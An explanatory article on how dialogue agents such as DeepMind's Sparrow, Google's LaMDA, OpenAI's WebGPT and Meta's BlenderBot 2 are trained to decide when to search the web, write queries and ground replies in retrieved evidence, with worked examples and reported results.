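# How dialogue agents are trained to decide when to search the web and to base their replies on what they find

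## What a dialogue agent that searches has to learn

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most now run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Many can also send queries to a search engine and read the results. At every turn, an agent with a search tool can reply from what the model learned in training, or search first and write its reply from the pages it finds. Developers have to train the agent to make that choice, write the queries and use the results.

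The most fully documented example is Sparrow, a research agent from the AI laboratory DeepMind. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sparrow was built and trained, and includes some of its conversations. Its underlying model is long outdated, but current products still follow the same steps when they search.

### How a language model writes a reply

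A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, its context, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply y after a context c is therefore a product:

P(y | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × P(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) × …

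Glaese and colleagues generated dialogue turns with Chinchilla, DeepMind's general-purpose language model. They gave it a hand-written prompt showing a well-behaved conversation, followed by the real conversation so far and the name of the next speaker. Chinchilla then continued the text as that speaker. A model steered this way, by instructions and examples in its context and without further training, is called a prompted model.

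The information in a reply comes from the context or from the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, and it is often enough. In a Sparrow conversation published by DeepMind, for example, a user asked who had stated "I think therefore I am", and Sparrow named René Descartes without looking anything up.

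Parametric knowledge goes out of date because the training text ends at a fixed date, called the knowledge cutoff, and the weights do not change after training. A model trained on text up to 2021 has no information about who was aboard the International Space Station in September 2022. Google's developer documentation cites access to information beyond the cutoff as a reason to connect a model to search.

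The other problem is invented facts, usually called hallucinations. Training rewards the model for predicting likely text, and when a fact appears thousands of times in the training text, the likely continuation is usually true. For an obscure person's birth year, the model may have learned little more than that a year belongs in that place, but it still produces one as fluently as if it were right. In *Augmented Language Models*, a survey of models with tools, Mialon, Dessì and colleagues (2023) traced such errors to the standard design, in which one fixed set of weights has to store everything and the context that could supply missing information is short. Contexts have since grown many times longer, but a long context helps only if it contains the right text, which a search tool can supply. The survey defines a tool as an external module that the model can call and whose output is then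 added to the model's context.

### One searching turn

On 9 September 2022, a user asked Sparrow when the current expedition to the International Space Station had launched. Sparrow replied that it had launched on 30 March 2022, with NASA astronaut Thomas Marshburn taking over as commander, and showed a passage from Wikipedia's article on Expedition 67 below its reply. The user then asked, "What do they do up there?" A turn like this has six steps.

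1. The conversation so far, with the new question at its end, forms the context.
2. The model makes a search decision: it either starts a search query or starts a reply. In the version of Sparrow that chose for itself, the model compared the label for a query with the label for a reply and continued with the more probable of the two.
3. The model writes the search query. The user's own words would make a poor one, since they mention neither astronauts nor a space station. The model has to recover from the previous turn that "they" are the crew and "up there" is the station.
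4. Software outside the model sends the query to Google Search and extracts a passage from the results. In this case the passage came from an article about an astronaut's daily routine.
5. The software adds the passage to the context under a label of its own. This retrieved text is the evidence, and Sparrow's interface also displays it to the user.
6. The model continues the longer context with a reply. Sparrow answered that the crew work on science experiments, monitor projects controlled from the ground, take part in medical experiments and keep the station "in tip-top shape", a phrase that comes straight from the passage.

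A grounded answer is a reply written with evidence in the context and meant to rest on that evidence. To the model, the evidence is more text. It makes some continuations more probable, but nothing in the mechanism forces the reply to agree with it or to use the right part of it. For example, the Wikipedia passage behind Sparrow's first reply in this conversation contains two dates: 30 March, when the expedition began with the departure of a Soyuz spacecraft from the station, and 18 March, when three of the cosmonauts launched. Sparrow gave 30 March to a user who had asked about a launch, which is right only if the user meant the start of the expedition rather than the lift-off.

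The user then said they had always wanted to be an astronaut, and asked whether Sparrow would go. Sparrow replied, without searching, that it was a computer program and could not go anywhere. This was an ungrounded answer, meaning that it relied only on parametric knowledge and the conversation, and it was the right kind of answer here.

Products in 2026 follow the same sequence but repeat steps more often. According to Google, its Gemini models analyse the prompt, decide whether a search can improve the answer and, if so, write one or more queries. Anthropic says Claude can search many times within one request. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model searches for "claude shannon birth date" to find out when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The software returns the query, the results and the cited reply as separate blocks, so a developer can inspect each step.

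### What conversation adds

Before Sparrow, DeepMind had built GopherCite, a system that answered single questions with quoted evidence. In that setting, every input is a complete question that the system can treat as a request for a fact. In conversation, people often leave out details that have already been mentioned, so a search query built from the latest message alone can omit the subject. One Sparrow user, after learning what kennel cough is, asked "How long is the incubation period?" without naming the illness. Another, after hearing that an Australian football club has a magpie as its mascot, asked "what about UK teams?" without mentioning magpies. Sparrow handled both questions, answering five to seven days to the first and Newcastle United's Monty Magpie to the second.

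Users also send many messages that don't ask for anything. When one wrote "Ok I understand", Sparrow offered further help and did not search. But when a user chatting happily about synaesthesia (a blending of the senses, in which letters or sounds may have colours) wrote "Yes!", Sparrow searched and replied with several sentences from a research paper on learning. Other messages are questions about the agent itself, such as "Sparrow, are you a human?" No web page can answer that for Sparrow, and searching on such a question can do harm because the pages it finds are by people and about people.

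### Deciding, querying and using the evidence

A dialogue agent that searches has to learn to decide whether to search, write a query that finds the right page, and base its reply on what the page contains. DeepMind's samples include turns in which the agent failed at one of these but succeeded at the other two.

A dialogue agent over-searches when it runs a search that does not improve its reply. For example, a user asking Sparrow about kennel cough had just learned that it was software and asked, "Can you catch kennel cough then?" Sparrow correctly replied that it had no body and could not, but then added a definition of the disease from a page it had found by searching. The page was about the right illness and the definition matched it, but the question did not need a search. The opposite mistake is answering from memory when the fact has changed since training. This is harder to notice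 because the reply looks like any other.

Sparrow's search query failed in a conversation about camping in Cornwall. Sparrow had recommended an adults-only campsite it called St John Inn, and the user asked whether it had a bar on site. Searching was sensible, and the reply, which mentioned a bar, real ales and a fine glass of wine, closely followed the page it retrieved. But that page described St John's Inn in Jersey, an island more than a hundred miles from Cornwall. DeepMind's authors, who describe their rating of these samples as cursory, marked the reply true and the evidence mostly supportive, an easy mistake to make when a reply is fluent and matches its source.

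A dialogue agent can find relevant evidence and still fail to use it. When a user asked whether IQ and synaesthesia are linked, Sparrow found an article about a University of Sussex study which suggested that training people to experience synaesthesia could raise their IQ. Sparrow then replied that, according to a research paper, there was no link. The Sparrow paper rates this reply mostly false but also marks the evidence as supportive, which is hard to reconcile with the passage. Earlier in the same conversation, the user had wondered whether people with synaesthesia have a different storage capacity in their synapses. Sparrow presented this guess as the finding of a paper, although the text it quoted from that paper does not mention synapses.

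Someone who reads only a bad final reply can't tell which ability failed, and a training method that receives only a low score can't identify it either.

### How training changes a model

A prompted model's skill at searching comes only from its pretraining and its prompt. To improve on that, developers change the model's weights or choose more carefully among its outputs.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further to reproduce example outputs. People write or select good replies and search queries, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability P(y | c) of each example. The method requires a good example for each kind of situation.

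Judging replies is often easier than writing them. A reward model is a second model, trained on human judgements, that gives any reply a score. Typically raters see several replies to the same conversation and pick the best. Training then fits the scores to those picks. In a common version, if reply A scores r_A and reply B scores r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

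Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

Reinforcement learning uses such scores to train the agent. The model writes its own replies, each reply receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more probable. The reward can come from a reward model, as in Sparrow, or from an automatic check of the final answer against a known one (an outcome reward). The reward can also apply to the earlier choices that led to the reply, so a model can learn to write better queries without being shown good ones.

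Reranking does not change the model's weights. The agent generates several candidate replies, which differ because it picks tokens partly at random. A reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The version of Sparrow in DeepMind's samples combined reinforcement learning with reranking over eight candidates. If some candidates are based on evidence and others are not, choosing the highest-scoring one also decides whether the reply uses evidence. Sparrow's training relied on this and used ratings of both kinds of answer.

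Reinforcement learning and reranking both push the agent towards replies that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model is trained only on raters' judgements. If raters like confident falsehoods, the agent will produce more of them. The agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on what the raters are asked to judge.

### Supported, plausible and correct

DeepMind asked raters two questions that were easier to answer than whether Sparrow's reply was true: whether it was plausible and whether it was supported. *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), DeepMind's short public account of the project, gives as the reason that checking Sparrow's answers for correctness is difficult even for experts. A reply is plausible if it is reasonable, on topic and could be true. It is supported if the evidence shown with it is enough to convince the rater that it is correct. Because both are the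 rater's judgements, a reply can be rated plausible and supported and still be incorrect.

In one of DeepMind's sample conversations, Sparrow gave an answer that was plausible and supported by its source but wrong. A user asked for the distance around the Earth, and Sparrow gave 24,901.461 miles at the equator and 24,859.73 miles from pole to pole, both correct and both on the retrieved page. The user then asked how long it would take to walk that far. Sparrow replied that at 3 miles per hour it would take 345.85 days around the equator and 344.69 days through the poles. The page it retrieved this time contains exactly those numbers, with the division written out, and DeepMind marked the reply supported and true. But that page starts from a polar distance of 24,817.971 miles, about 42 miles too short. With the distance from Sparrow's previous turn, the polar walk takes 24,859.73 ÷ 3 ÷ 24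 = 345.27 days, about 14 hours longer than Sparrow said. The error is harmless here, but the same thing can happen with the dose of a medicine.

A little later the user asked why the Earth's circumference is longer around the equator than around the poles. Sparrow correctly explained that the Earth bulges at the equator, but the passage shown with the reply gave only the polar circumference and some history of its measurement. The authors rated the reply true but its evidence mostly unsupportive.

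A reply can also be supported without being plausible. When asked which languages people speak in Somalia, Sparrow listed the countries where Somali has official status. Nearly every word of the reply is in the Wikipedia passage, but it answers a different question. Raters therefore have to judge both support and plausibility.

When Sparrow answered factual questions with evidence, raters judged its answers both plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. This headline figure doesn't measure how often the answers were correct.

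## Getting a first searching agent from a prompt

DeepMind wanted to train Sparrow on people's ratings of its searches and of whether its replies were plausible and supported. But a language model fresh from pretraining only continues text. It sends no search queries, so raters have nothing to rate. Existing datasets didn't fill the gap either. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, the GopherCite paper, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) report that none was good enough to teach a model to answer with evidence in the format they needed.

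Developers can pay people to search the web and write answers, then train a model on recordings of their work. OpenAI's WebGPT and Google's LaMDA started from such demonstrations, which Menick and colleagues call standard but expensive. DeepMind used a cheaper method called few-shot prompting, in which its researchers wrote a few worked examples into a prompt. A language model tends to continue the pattern in its context, so after several examples in which a question leads to a query, a page and a reply, it will most likely follow a new question with a query. The results are uneven, but raters can judge them, and developers can then use the ratings to train a better model.

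### Conditioning a model on Google results

DeepMind had already tried this on single questions. In *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) connected Google Search to Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, without changing any of them. Their prompt held 15 worked examples, each with a passage labelled as evidence, a question and an answer. One example had a passage about the novel *Life of Pi*, a question about the tiger's name, and the answer "Richard Parker". A new passage and question followed the last example, and Gopher filled in the answer. Scores fell on every dataset when the researchers put the question before the passage, and so further from the answer.

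The whole system worked in four steps.

1. Software sent the question to Google word for word and downloaded the top 20 pages, which averaged about 2,000 words each.
2. It cut the pages into paragraphs of six sentences and ranked them by the words they shared with the question, giving rarer words more weight.
3. Gopher read each of the 50 best paragraphs separately and wrote four answers to each, which made 200 candidates.
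4. The system scored the candidates and returned the best one.

This method reranks answers without a reward model, using scores computed from language models' probabilities. The simplest score is the probability of the answer given the question and the paragraph. Used alone, this score made results worse once the number of paragraphs passed a certain point. Lazaridou and colleagues suspect that the model gives a high probability to wrong answers that appear in the paragraph.

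A second score, P(question | paragraph, answer), measures how well the paragraph and the candidate answer predict the question. If the candidate for the tiger's name is "Yann Martel", who wrote the book, this score counts against it, because that answer makes a question about the author more probable than one about the tiger. The full system combined both scores with several other probabilities.

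The table shows the percentage of questions Gopher answered correctly in Lazaridou and colleagues' experiments. A closed-book model answers using only the knowledge stored in its parameters. To keep the comparison fair, closed-book Gopher also generated 200 answers to each question and returned the most probable one.

| Dataset | Closed-book | Google results, simplest score | Google results, combined score | Dataset's own evidence |
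|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (single facts) | 25.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 | 61.7 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several pages) | 21.2 | 26.3 | 30.3 | 54.8 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 44.5 | 52.0 | 57.2 | 66.6 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 61.0 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 80.4 |

Evidence helped on all four datasets, but on Natural Questions most of the gain came from reading many passages and choosing among the answers. With one passage and one answer, the score rose only from 21.7% to 23.1%. The search usually found the right answer, which appeared in at least one of the 50 paragraphs for 85% of these questions. Gopher often failed to pick it out, but the scoring also understates its performance, because on the first two datasets an answer counts only if it exactly matches a listed one.

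On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a model with 7 billion weights that read Google results also beat closed-book Gopher, which is forty times larger. On about 80 questions about facts from 2021 onwards, after Gopher's training data ended, Google results raised the score from 15.8% to 22.4%. Scores rose as expected, but the gain amounts to only about five more correct answers.

The system ran a search for every question and used the question itself as the query. This failed more often when the answer needed several facts. On HotpotQA, the 50 paragraphs contained the answer only 55.5% of the time. One HotpotQA question asks how Yeshahework Yilma's mother was related to the emperor of Ethiopia from 1930 to 1974. A person would look up the mother first and then the emperor. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that a model would need to learn to search, for example by splitting such questions into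 simpler ones.

### GopherCite's first training data

Menick and colleagues used prompting to produce training data for GopherCite, DeepMind's system for answering single questions. They took questions from Natural Questions and from ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They retrieved pages from Google and prompted Gopher to write tens of thousands of candidate answers with evidence. Paid raters then checked the candidates, and the researchers kept about 5,000 that were plausible and supported. Supervised fine-tuning on these examples produced the first trained version of GopherCite.

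For Natural Questions, the researchers wrote five worked examples by hand, each with a quotation, and drew from them at random for the prompt. ELI5 answers are longer and follow the page less closely, so for those the researchers prompted Gopher only for the answer. A separate program then searched the page for the passage most similar to the answer and attached it as the quotation. Gopher learned from the examples to choose reasonable evidence but often altered the wording, especially in long quotations, so the researchers had to block any token that would depart from the source.

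A prompted model can be useful here even if it is unreliable. On a test set of ELI5 questions, the better of two prompted versions of Gopher gave plausible and supported answers only 42% of the time. Raters can discard the failures, but they can only choose among the answers the prompt produces. GopherCite also sent the user's question to Google unchanged, so its first training data contained no model-written queries and no decisions about whether to search.

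### Sparrow's evidence prompt

A user's latest message alone often makes a poor search query, so Glaese and colleagues wrote a prompt that has the model write queries as well as replies. The prompt is a script with roles for User, Sparrow, Search Query and Search Results. Chinchilla searches by writing a line for Search Query, just as it writes Sparrow's lines, and software fills in the Search Results lines with text from the web.

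The prompt opens by describing Sparrow as knowledgeable, polite and truthful. It then describes how Sparrow can use Google when it needs to and answers carefully, "providing only information supported by the results". The next line gives the current date, which software fills in each day. Without this line, the model could only guess from its training text what a user means by "today" or "the current expedition". A sample conversation follows, with nine user messages, seven of which lead to a search.

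In the first of these searches, the user asks "Why?" after hearing that the sky is blue, and the query is "why is sky blue". Sparrow explains that the cause is Rayleigh scattering. The user then asks, "Who was Raleigh?" A search for that misspelling would probably find Sir Walter Raleigh, the Elizabethan explorer. The query in the prompt is "who was Rayleigh", which uses the correct spelling from Sparrow's previous reply. It leads to the Wikipedia article on Lord Rayleigh, and Sparrow replies that he was a British mathematician who won the 1904 Nobel Prize in Physics. This example shows the model that a query should express what the user means, and that earlier turns can reveal it.

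Later the user asks what year Big Ben was transported from Paris, which never happened. Sparrow's query is "big ben", which finds the Wikipedia article placing the bell at the Palace of Westminster in London. A query that repeated the user's claim would favour pages that mention Big Ben and Paris together, whether or not they support the claim. Sparrow replies that this is a very strange question, that Big Ben was never in Paris, and that it is the nickname of a bell in London. A model that had only seen examples of direct answers might well supply a year. From this example, the model can learn to search for the subject of a question without its assumptions, and to correct the user when the evidence contradicts them.

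In another exchange, the user asks about today's weather. Sparrow asks for a location before searching, because no query could succeed without one.

### How Sparrow wrote a turn

The prompted version that searched at every turn followed a fixed procedure.

1. Software joins the evidence prompt, the conversation so far and the label for a search query into one text.
2. Chinchilla continues this text with a query. At each step it draws at random from the likeliest tokens, using just enough of them to cover 80% of the probability. The query ends when the model begins a new label, which the software then discards.
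3. Software sends the query to Google with the filter for explicit content switched on. It leaves out pages from Reddit, because some of the test questions came from there and the results could include their answers.
4. Software downloads a page from the results and extracts its text. It then looks for the place that matches Google's snippet, the short extract that appears under a search result.
5. From that place it cuts a fragment of at most 500 characters. The fragment starts up to 100 characters before the snippet, at the beginning of a sentence or paragraph where possible.
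6. If the snippet and the page text match with a score below 0.75, software throws the page text away and uses the snippet alone. This happens when the page has changed since Google read it, or when the snippet came from a part of the page that text extraction removes.
7. Software adds the page title and the fragment to the conversation as search results, followed by Sparrow's label, and Chinchilla writes the reply.

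The fragments are short because the model's context held only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The evidence prompt took up about 800 of those words, and the conversation, query, fragment and new reply had to share the rest. Each reply therefore drew on one fragment of about 80 words. GopherCite had used much longer extracts, but Glaese and colleagues used shorter ones to leave room for the dialogue. They list the use of only one fragment at a time among Sparrow's main weaknesses.

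The researchers wrote a separate prompt for turns without evidence. It has the same opening description but no search roles. In its sample conversation, Sparrow answers simple factual questions directly, declines to give political opinions, refers a user with a tingling leg to a doctor, and says it does not know what day it is. The software adds the current conversation and Sparrow's label to this prompt, and the model writes the reply in one step.

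With these two prompts, the same Chinchilla model could act as an agent that always searched or as one that never did. A third version decided at each turn whether to search. These prompted agents produced the first replies for raters to compare.

### What a prompt leaves unlearned

A model copies the bad habits of the worked examples in its prompt as well as the good ones. In Sparrow's prompt, the example reply about Big Ben repeats more than 30 consecutive words of the Wikipedia passage. The trained Sparrow also often copied its evidence word for word, which Glaese and colleagues report as a flaw. The prompt may be one cause, although raters who reward well-supported replies could also encourage copying.

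Some of the examples also break the prompt's own instruction to state only what the results support. Asked why the Nobel Prize is so prestigious, Sparrow cites a BBC article and adds that the prize is "really hard to get", which the quoted passage does not mention. The weather result for London reads only "Cloudy" with 16° and 60°, but Sparrow reports a maximum daytime temperature of 16 degrees Celsius. The statement that Big Ben was never in Paris also goes beyond its source, which gives the bell's present location but not its history. In GopherCite's prompt, half of the example answer about car mirrors has no basis in the page. These additions are all harmless and mostly reasonable, but a model that imitates them learns to add a little to its evidence, and it has no way to tell a safe addition from an invented one.

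Developers can rewrite the examples, and Glaese and colleagues revised their prompt after watching how the model behaved. But nine user messages can't cover everything people say to a dialogue agent, and in a context of 2,048 tokens each new example leaves less room for the conversation.

The prompted model's errors can also end up in the data used to train its successor. Raters filter out bad replies more easily than mediocre searches, because they can check a reply's claims against the evidence shown beside it but can't see the better page that a different query would have found.

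Prompting also gives the model no feedback on its queries. A search engine returns something for almost any string of words, and the model then writes a fluent reply from whatever comes back. For example, nothing in Sparrow's reply about the inn in Jersey showed that the search had failed. Ratings provided only some of this missing feedback. When Glaese and colleagues later trained Sparrow with reinforcement learning, a reward model scored each query without counting the score of the reply that followed.

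### Tool calls in current assistants

Developers who add web search to an assistant in 2026 no longer write a script like Sparrow's, because current models learn during training how to make tool calls. A tool call is a structured message that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as a search query.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes this for two models with downloadable weights. After pretraining, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields to teach the models to reason step by step and use tools. The training used a fixed conversation format that, like Sparrow's script, labels each message with a role. When instructions conflict, system messages take priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages. Because tool output ranks last, a command hidden in a web page should not override the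 user's request. The format has separate channels for the model's reasoning, its tool calls and its answer to the user. The model can call tools while reasoning, whereas Sparrow could search only once, before it began its reply.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude has been trained on thousands of successful runs with certain tools in their exact format, so it calls them more reliably and recovers from errors better than with a custom tool that does the same job. The claim covers Anthropic's tools for running commands, editing files, storing notes and controlling a desktop or browser, but not web search, which runs on Anthropic's servers.

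The prompt still matters, but it now mainly describes the tools. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, its software combines the tool definitions and the developer's own text into a system prompt, which is a block of instructions placed before the conversation. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well a tool works. It recommends at least three or four sentences on what the tool does, when the model should use it and when it should not. For a tool that looks up share prices, "Gets the stock price for a ticker" is a poor description, while a good one adds that the tool is for questions about the current or most recent price and returns nothing else about the company. Developers can also attach sample inputs to many tools, but not to web search.

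The model decides when to search. OpenAI tells developers that its models will typically search when a prompt asks for information from after the training cutoff. The triggers listed in Anthropic's *Web search tool* include recent news, current prices and facts about people or companies that may have changed, while greetings, creative writing and established facts get a direct reply. Developers can use the system prompt to tell the model to search more readily or to prefer direct answers, and they can cap the number of searches in a turn.

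## Learning to search from people's conversations and corrections

Sparrow's prompt contained only nine user messages. A developer with more money can record thousands of people searching the web as they talk, then use supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to imitate them. The recordings can include the decision to search, the query, the passage the person relied on and the reply. Most projects recorded only some of these, so their models could learn only those parts by imitation.

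### Wizards and apprentices

For *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (2021), Komeili, Shuster and Weston of Facebook's AI laboratory had pairs of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) hold conversations. One worker, the apprentice, played a character with an interest, such as a tennis fan whose favourite player is Rafael Nadal. The other, the wizard, had a search engine beside the chat window and played the part a model would later take over. At each turn the wizard could type a query, open the results, click on useful sentences and write a reply. Wizards could also try another query or ignore the results.

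The resulting dataset, Wizard of the Internet, contains 9,633 conversations and 48,375 searches. Wizards searched on 84.81% of their turns, usually with a single query, and used the results about 80% of the time. Wikipedia, the only source in most earlier work, accounted for less than a tenth of the queries.

Komeili and colleagues trained two models separately on these records. The query generator learns to produce the wizard's query from the conversation so far. The reply generator learns to produce the wizard's reply from the conversation and five retrieved pages. In use, the query generator writes a query, Bing returns pages, and the reply generator uses them to write a reply. No part of the system decides whether to search, so it searches at every turn.

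The reply generator could learn from the pages that the wizards had found or from those that the trained query generator found. When the finished system had to rely on its own searches, a reply generator trained on the query generator's pages scored 17.7 out of 100 for word overlap with human replies, compared with 14.1 for one trained on the wizards' pages. The wizards' pages are more likely to contain the facts in the wizards' replies, but a model trained only on such well-chosen pages is poorly prepared for the ones its own queries return.

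For the human evaluation, crowdworkers chatted with the searching system and with a model that Komeili and colleagues had trained on the same conversations without web pages. After each reply, the workers ticked the descriptions that applied to it. They judged about 750 replies from each system.

| Judgement | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Factually incorrect | 7.1% | 5.3% |
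| Consistent | 66.5% | 76.1% |
| Engaging | 69.9% | 81.4% |

Search helped on every measure, but the evidence on factual errors is weak. The percentages correspond to about 54 incorrect replies without search and 40 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of search. The model without search was trained on replies that wizards wrote with pages in front of them, which could have taught it to state specific facts it had no source for.

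The searching system made its own mistakes at different steps. In one conversation it left the name of a music venue, Elsewhere, out of its query. In another it had relevant pages but wrongly named Bruno Mars as a contributor to the Cardi B song "Bodak Yellow", apparently because he and Cardi B had worked together on other songs. Sometimes it had the right page but gave a bland reply that ignored it.

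### Why the wizards' searches say little about when not to search

The 84.81% figure is partly a result of how the task was designed. Komeili and colleagues asked for in-depth conversations about the apprentice's interests, told workers to skip greetings and screened them partly on whether they used search. Ordinary users send many messages like "Ok I understand", but this dataset contains few. A model trained on it to decide whether to search could be correct about 85% of the time by always searching.

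The remaining turns, in which the wizard didn't search, are also an uncertain guide to when a model should search. A wizard who follows tennis can discuss Nadal from memory, while one who doesn't has to look him up. These choices depend on what the wizard knows, which differs from the knowledge stored in a model's parameters. Copying a person's decision not to search could therefore teach a model to answer from memory when it lacks reliable knowledge of the subject.

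### Drafting a reply and then checking it

Google's LaMDA is a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion weights. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe training the models to draft a reply first and then research the claims in it.

1. The model writes a draft reply, which the user does not see.
2. In a research step, the model reads the conversation and the draft. It then writes a line addressed either to a set of tools or to the user.
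3. If the line is for the tools, software passes it to a calculator, a translator and an information retrieval system, and adds the output to the context.
4. The research step repeats until the model addresses a line to the user. That line is the final reply. Developers set a limit on the number of rounds, which was four in the paper's example.

In that example, a user asked LaMDA what it thought of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft reply praised them and added that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. That claim is implausible because Miró's active years were over before Gascoigne held a solo exhibition. LaMDA searched for the two names together, found nothing connecting them, and repeated the query to get the next result. The final reply dropped Miró and said that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture, with a link to the source.

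A system that looked only at the user's message might not have searched here, since the user had asked for an opinion, but the model's draft reply made claims that needed evidence. The drawback of drafting first is that the model searches for support for claims it has already made, when it might have made better ones if it had read about the subject first.

To train the research step, crowdworkers went through conversations with LaMDA one statement at a time. They marked a statement as good if it made no claim that might need a source, if its claims were only about the character LaMDA was playing, or if they were common sense. Otherwise, they researched the claims with the same tools the model would have, then rewrote the statement and cited any web pages they had used. This produced 40,000 annotated turns. Workers also labelled the model's own queries and rewrites as correct or incorrect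 for another 9,000 turns.

These annotations include many cases in which a person decided no research was needed, while the wizards' conversations contain few. A worker's judgement of what counts as common sense also depends less on personal expertise than a wizard's choice to answer from memory does.

Thoppilan and colleagues measured groundedness, the share of replies with claims about the outside world that authoritative sources could support. The largest LaMDA model reached 73.2%, and 65% of its replies that needed a citation had one. These figures come from 784 replies, each judged by three workers. Some of the improvement over the pretrained model came from earlier fine-tuning for quality and safety, not from research. LaMDA was still far behind crowdworkers who had search tools.

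Some of the remaining errors were basic. LaMDA correctly told a user that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, then said a few turns later that he had brought back moon rocks. Thoppilan and colleagues report that their progress was limited to simple questions of fact.

### Recording every step of browsing

Wizards and LaMDA's annotators worked with search results, but the people OpenAI's WebGPT learned from also moved around inside web pages. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a text-only browser for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. The model can search Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on a page, go back, or quote a passage for later use. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer from the question and the saved quotations.

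The model starts each command with a fresh context, so it has no memory beyond a written summary of its progress. Nakano and colleagues show one such summary, which lists a search for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", a visit to a birdwatching site, a quotation saved from it and a return to the results. The current page and the number of actions left appear below that.

A pretrained model could not use this browser because it had not learned which commands were valid. Contractors answered questions in a graphical version that gave them nearly the same information and actions as the model. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to reproduce the contractors' commands, a form of supervised fine-tuning they call behaviour cloning. They collected 6,209 demonstrations, 92% of them for ELI5 questions. Each demonstration took about 15 minutes, for a total of roughly 1,550 hours. Most of the contractors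 had at least an undergraduate degree.

More demonstrations would have improved the imitating model only slowly. Doubling their number raised its reward model score by about 0.13 points. When two answers differ by that little, raters prefer the higher-scoring one only about 53% of the time. The next small improvement would have taken another 1,550 hours of work.

Imitation also rewards the model for matching people's commands whether or not the answer is good. Nakano and colleagues therefore also trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers. When they used it to pick the best of 64 candidate answers, raters preferred the chosen answers to the purely imitating model's 68% of the time. Raters also preferred them to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time, which imitation alone would not be expected to achieve.

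The demonstrations also didn't prepare WebGPT for every kind of question. On a test of common misconceptions, it was more truthful than GPT-3 without a browser but sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues suspect it made such mistakes because the test questions were too different from those on ELI5.

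WebGPT browsed for every question. Demonstrators could abandon a question as nonsensical or controversial, but their records contain no examples of someone answering directly because no search was needed.

### Corrections from people using the agent

Demonstrations show what people do in conversations they conduct themselves, so they may never include the situations an agent creates once it is in use, such as having to follow up a bad search. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, collected corrections in those situations. They gave Meta's agents to crowdworkers who wanted help with tasks such as finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas or choosing gravel for a driveway.

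The worker marked each reply as satisfactory or not and could describe the problem in their own words. They then chose what would have improved the turn, and this choice determined the next prompt in the interface.

- If the query was at fault, the worker wrote a better one.
- If the agent had overlooked relevant results, the worker selected the part it should have used.
- If something else was wrong, the worker wrote a better reply.

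The conversation then continued using the correction. For instance, the agent had to run the worker's query on its next turn. This kept one failed search from ruining the rest of the conversation, and let workers comment on later steps that a poor agent would otherwise never have reached.

In the first round of training data, workers accepted 52% of 38,523 replies. They rejected 13% because of a poor search query, 18% because of poor use of the search results, and 17% because of some other problem with the reply. Correcting only the final replies would therefore have missed many of the causes.

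Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot 2, an agent built on the work of Komeili and colleagues, with different kinds of feedback, and the table shows the results. The scores come from new conversations with crowdworkers. The last two columns show how often the workers blamed the search query and how often they blamed the agent's use of the search results.

| Feedback used in training | Good replies | Query at fault | Use of results at fault |
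|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 12.1% | 18.6% |
| Comments in the worker's own words | 37.0% | 11.6% | 17.6% |
| Good or bad ratings | 37.8% | 11.4% | 17.3% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 11.6% | 18.3% |
| Corrections to individual steps | 42.0% | 8.4% | 20.8% |
| Corrections to individual steps, plus ratings | 47.0% | 8.4% | 16.1% |

Training BlenderBot 2 on corrected replies barely changed how often its search queries were at fault, while training it on corrections to individual steps cut that rate by almost a third. An agent evidently learns little about writing queries from better replies. The step corrections alone did not improve BlenderBot 2's use of search results. It has no separate step for picking out the relevant passage, so the researchers could train that skill only indirectly. In SeeKeR, which has such a step, the same kind of training reduced both faulty queries and poor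 use of results.

The best results came from combining corrections with ratings. For both rows that use ratings, Xu and colleagues trained the model to estimate, for each possible next token, whether it would lead to a reply people rate as good. The agent combined this estimate with the ordinary token probabilities as it wrote. Ratings complement corrections well because they are much quicker to give.

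Real users may be less helpful than these workers, who were paid to give feedback. Xu and colleagues warn that asking for detailed corrections could put people off using an agent, and that hostile users could teach it falsehoods. The feedback form let workers ask for a better query but had no specific option for saying that the agent should not have searched.

### Training a query writer without human queries

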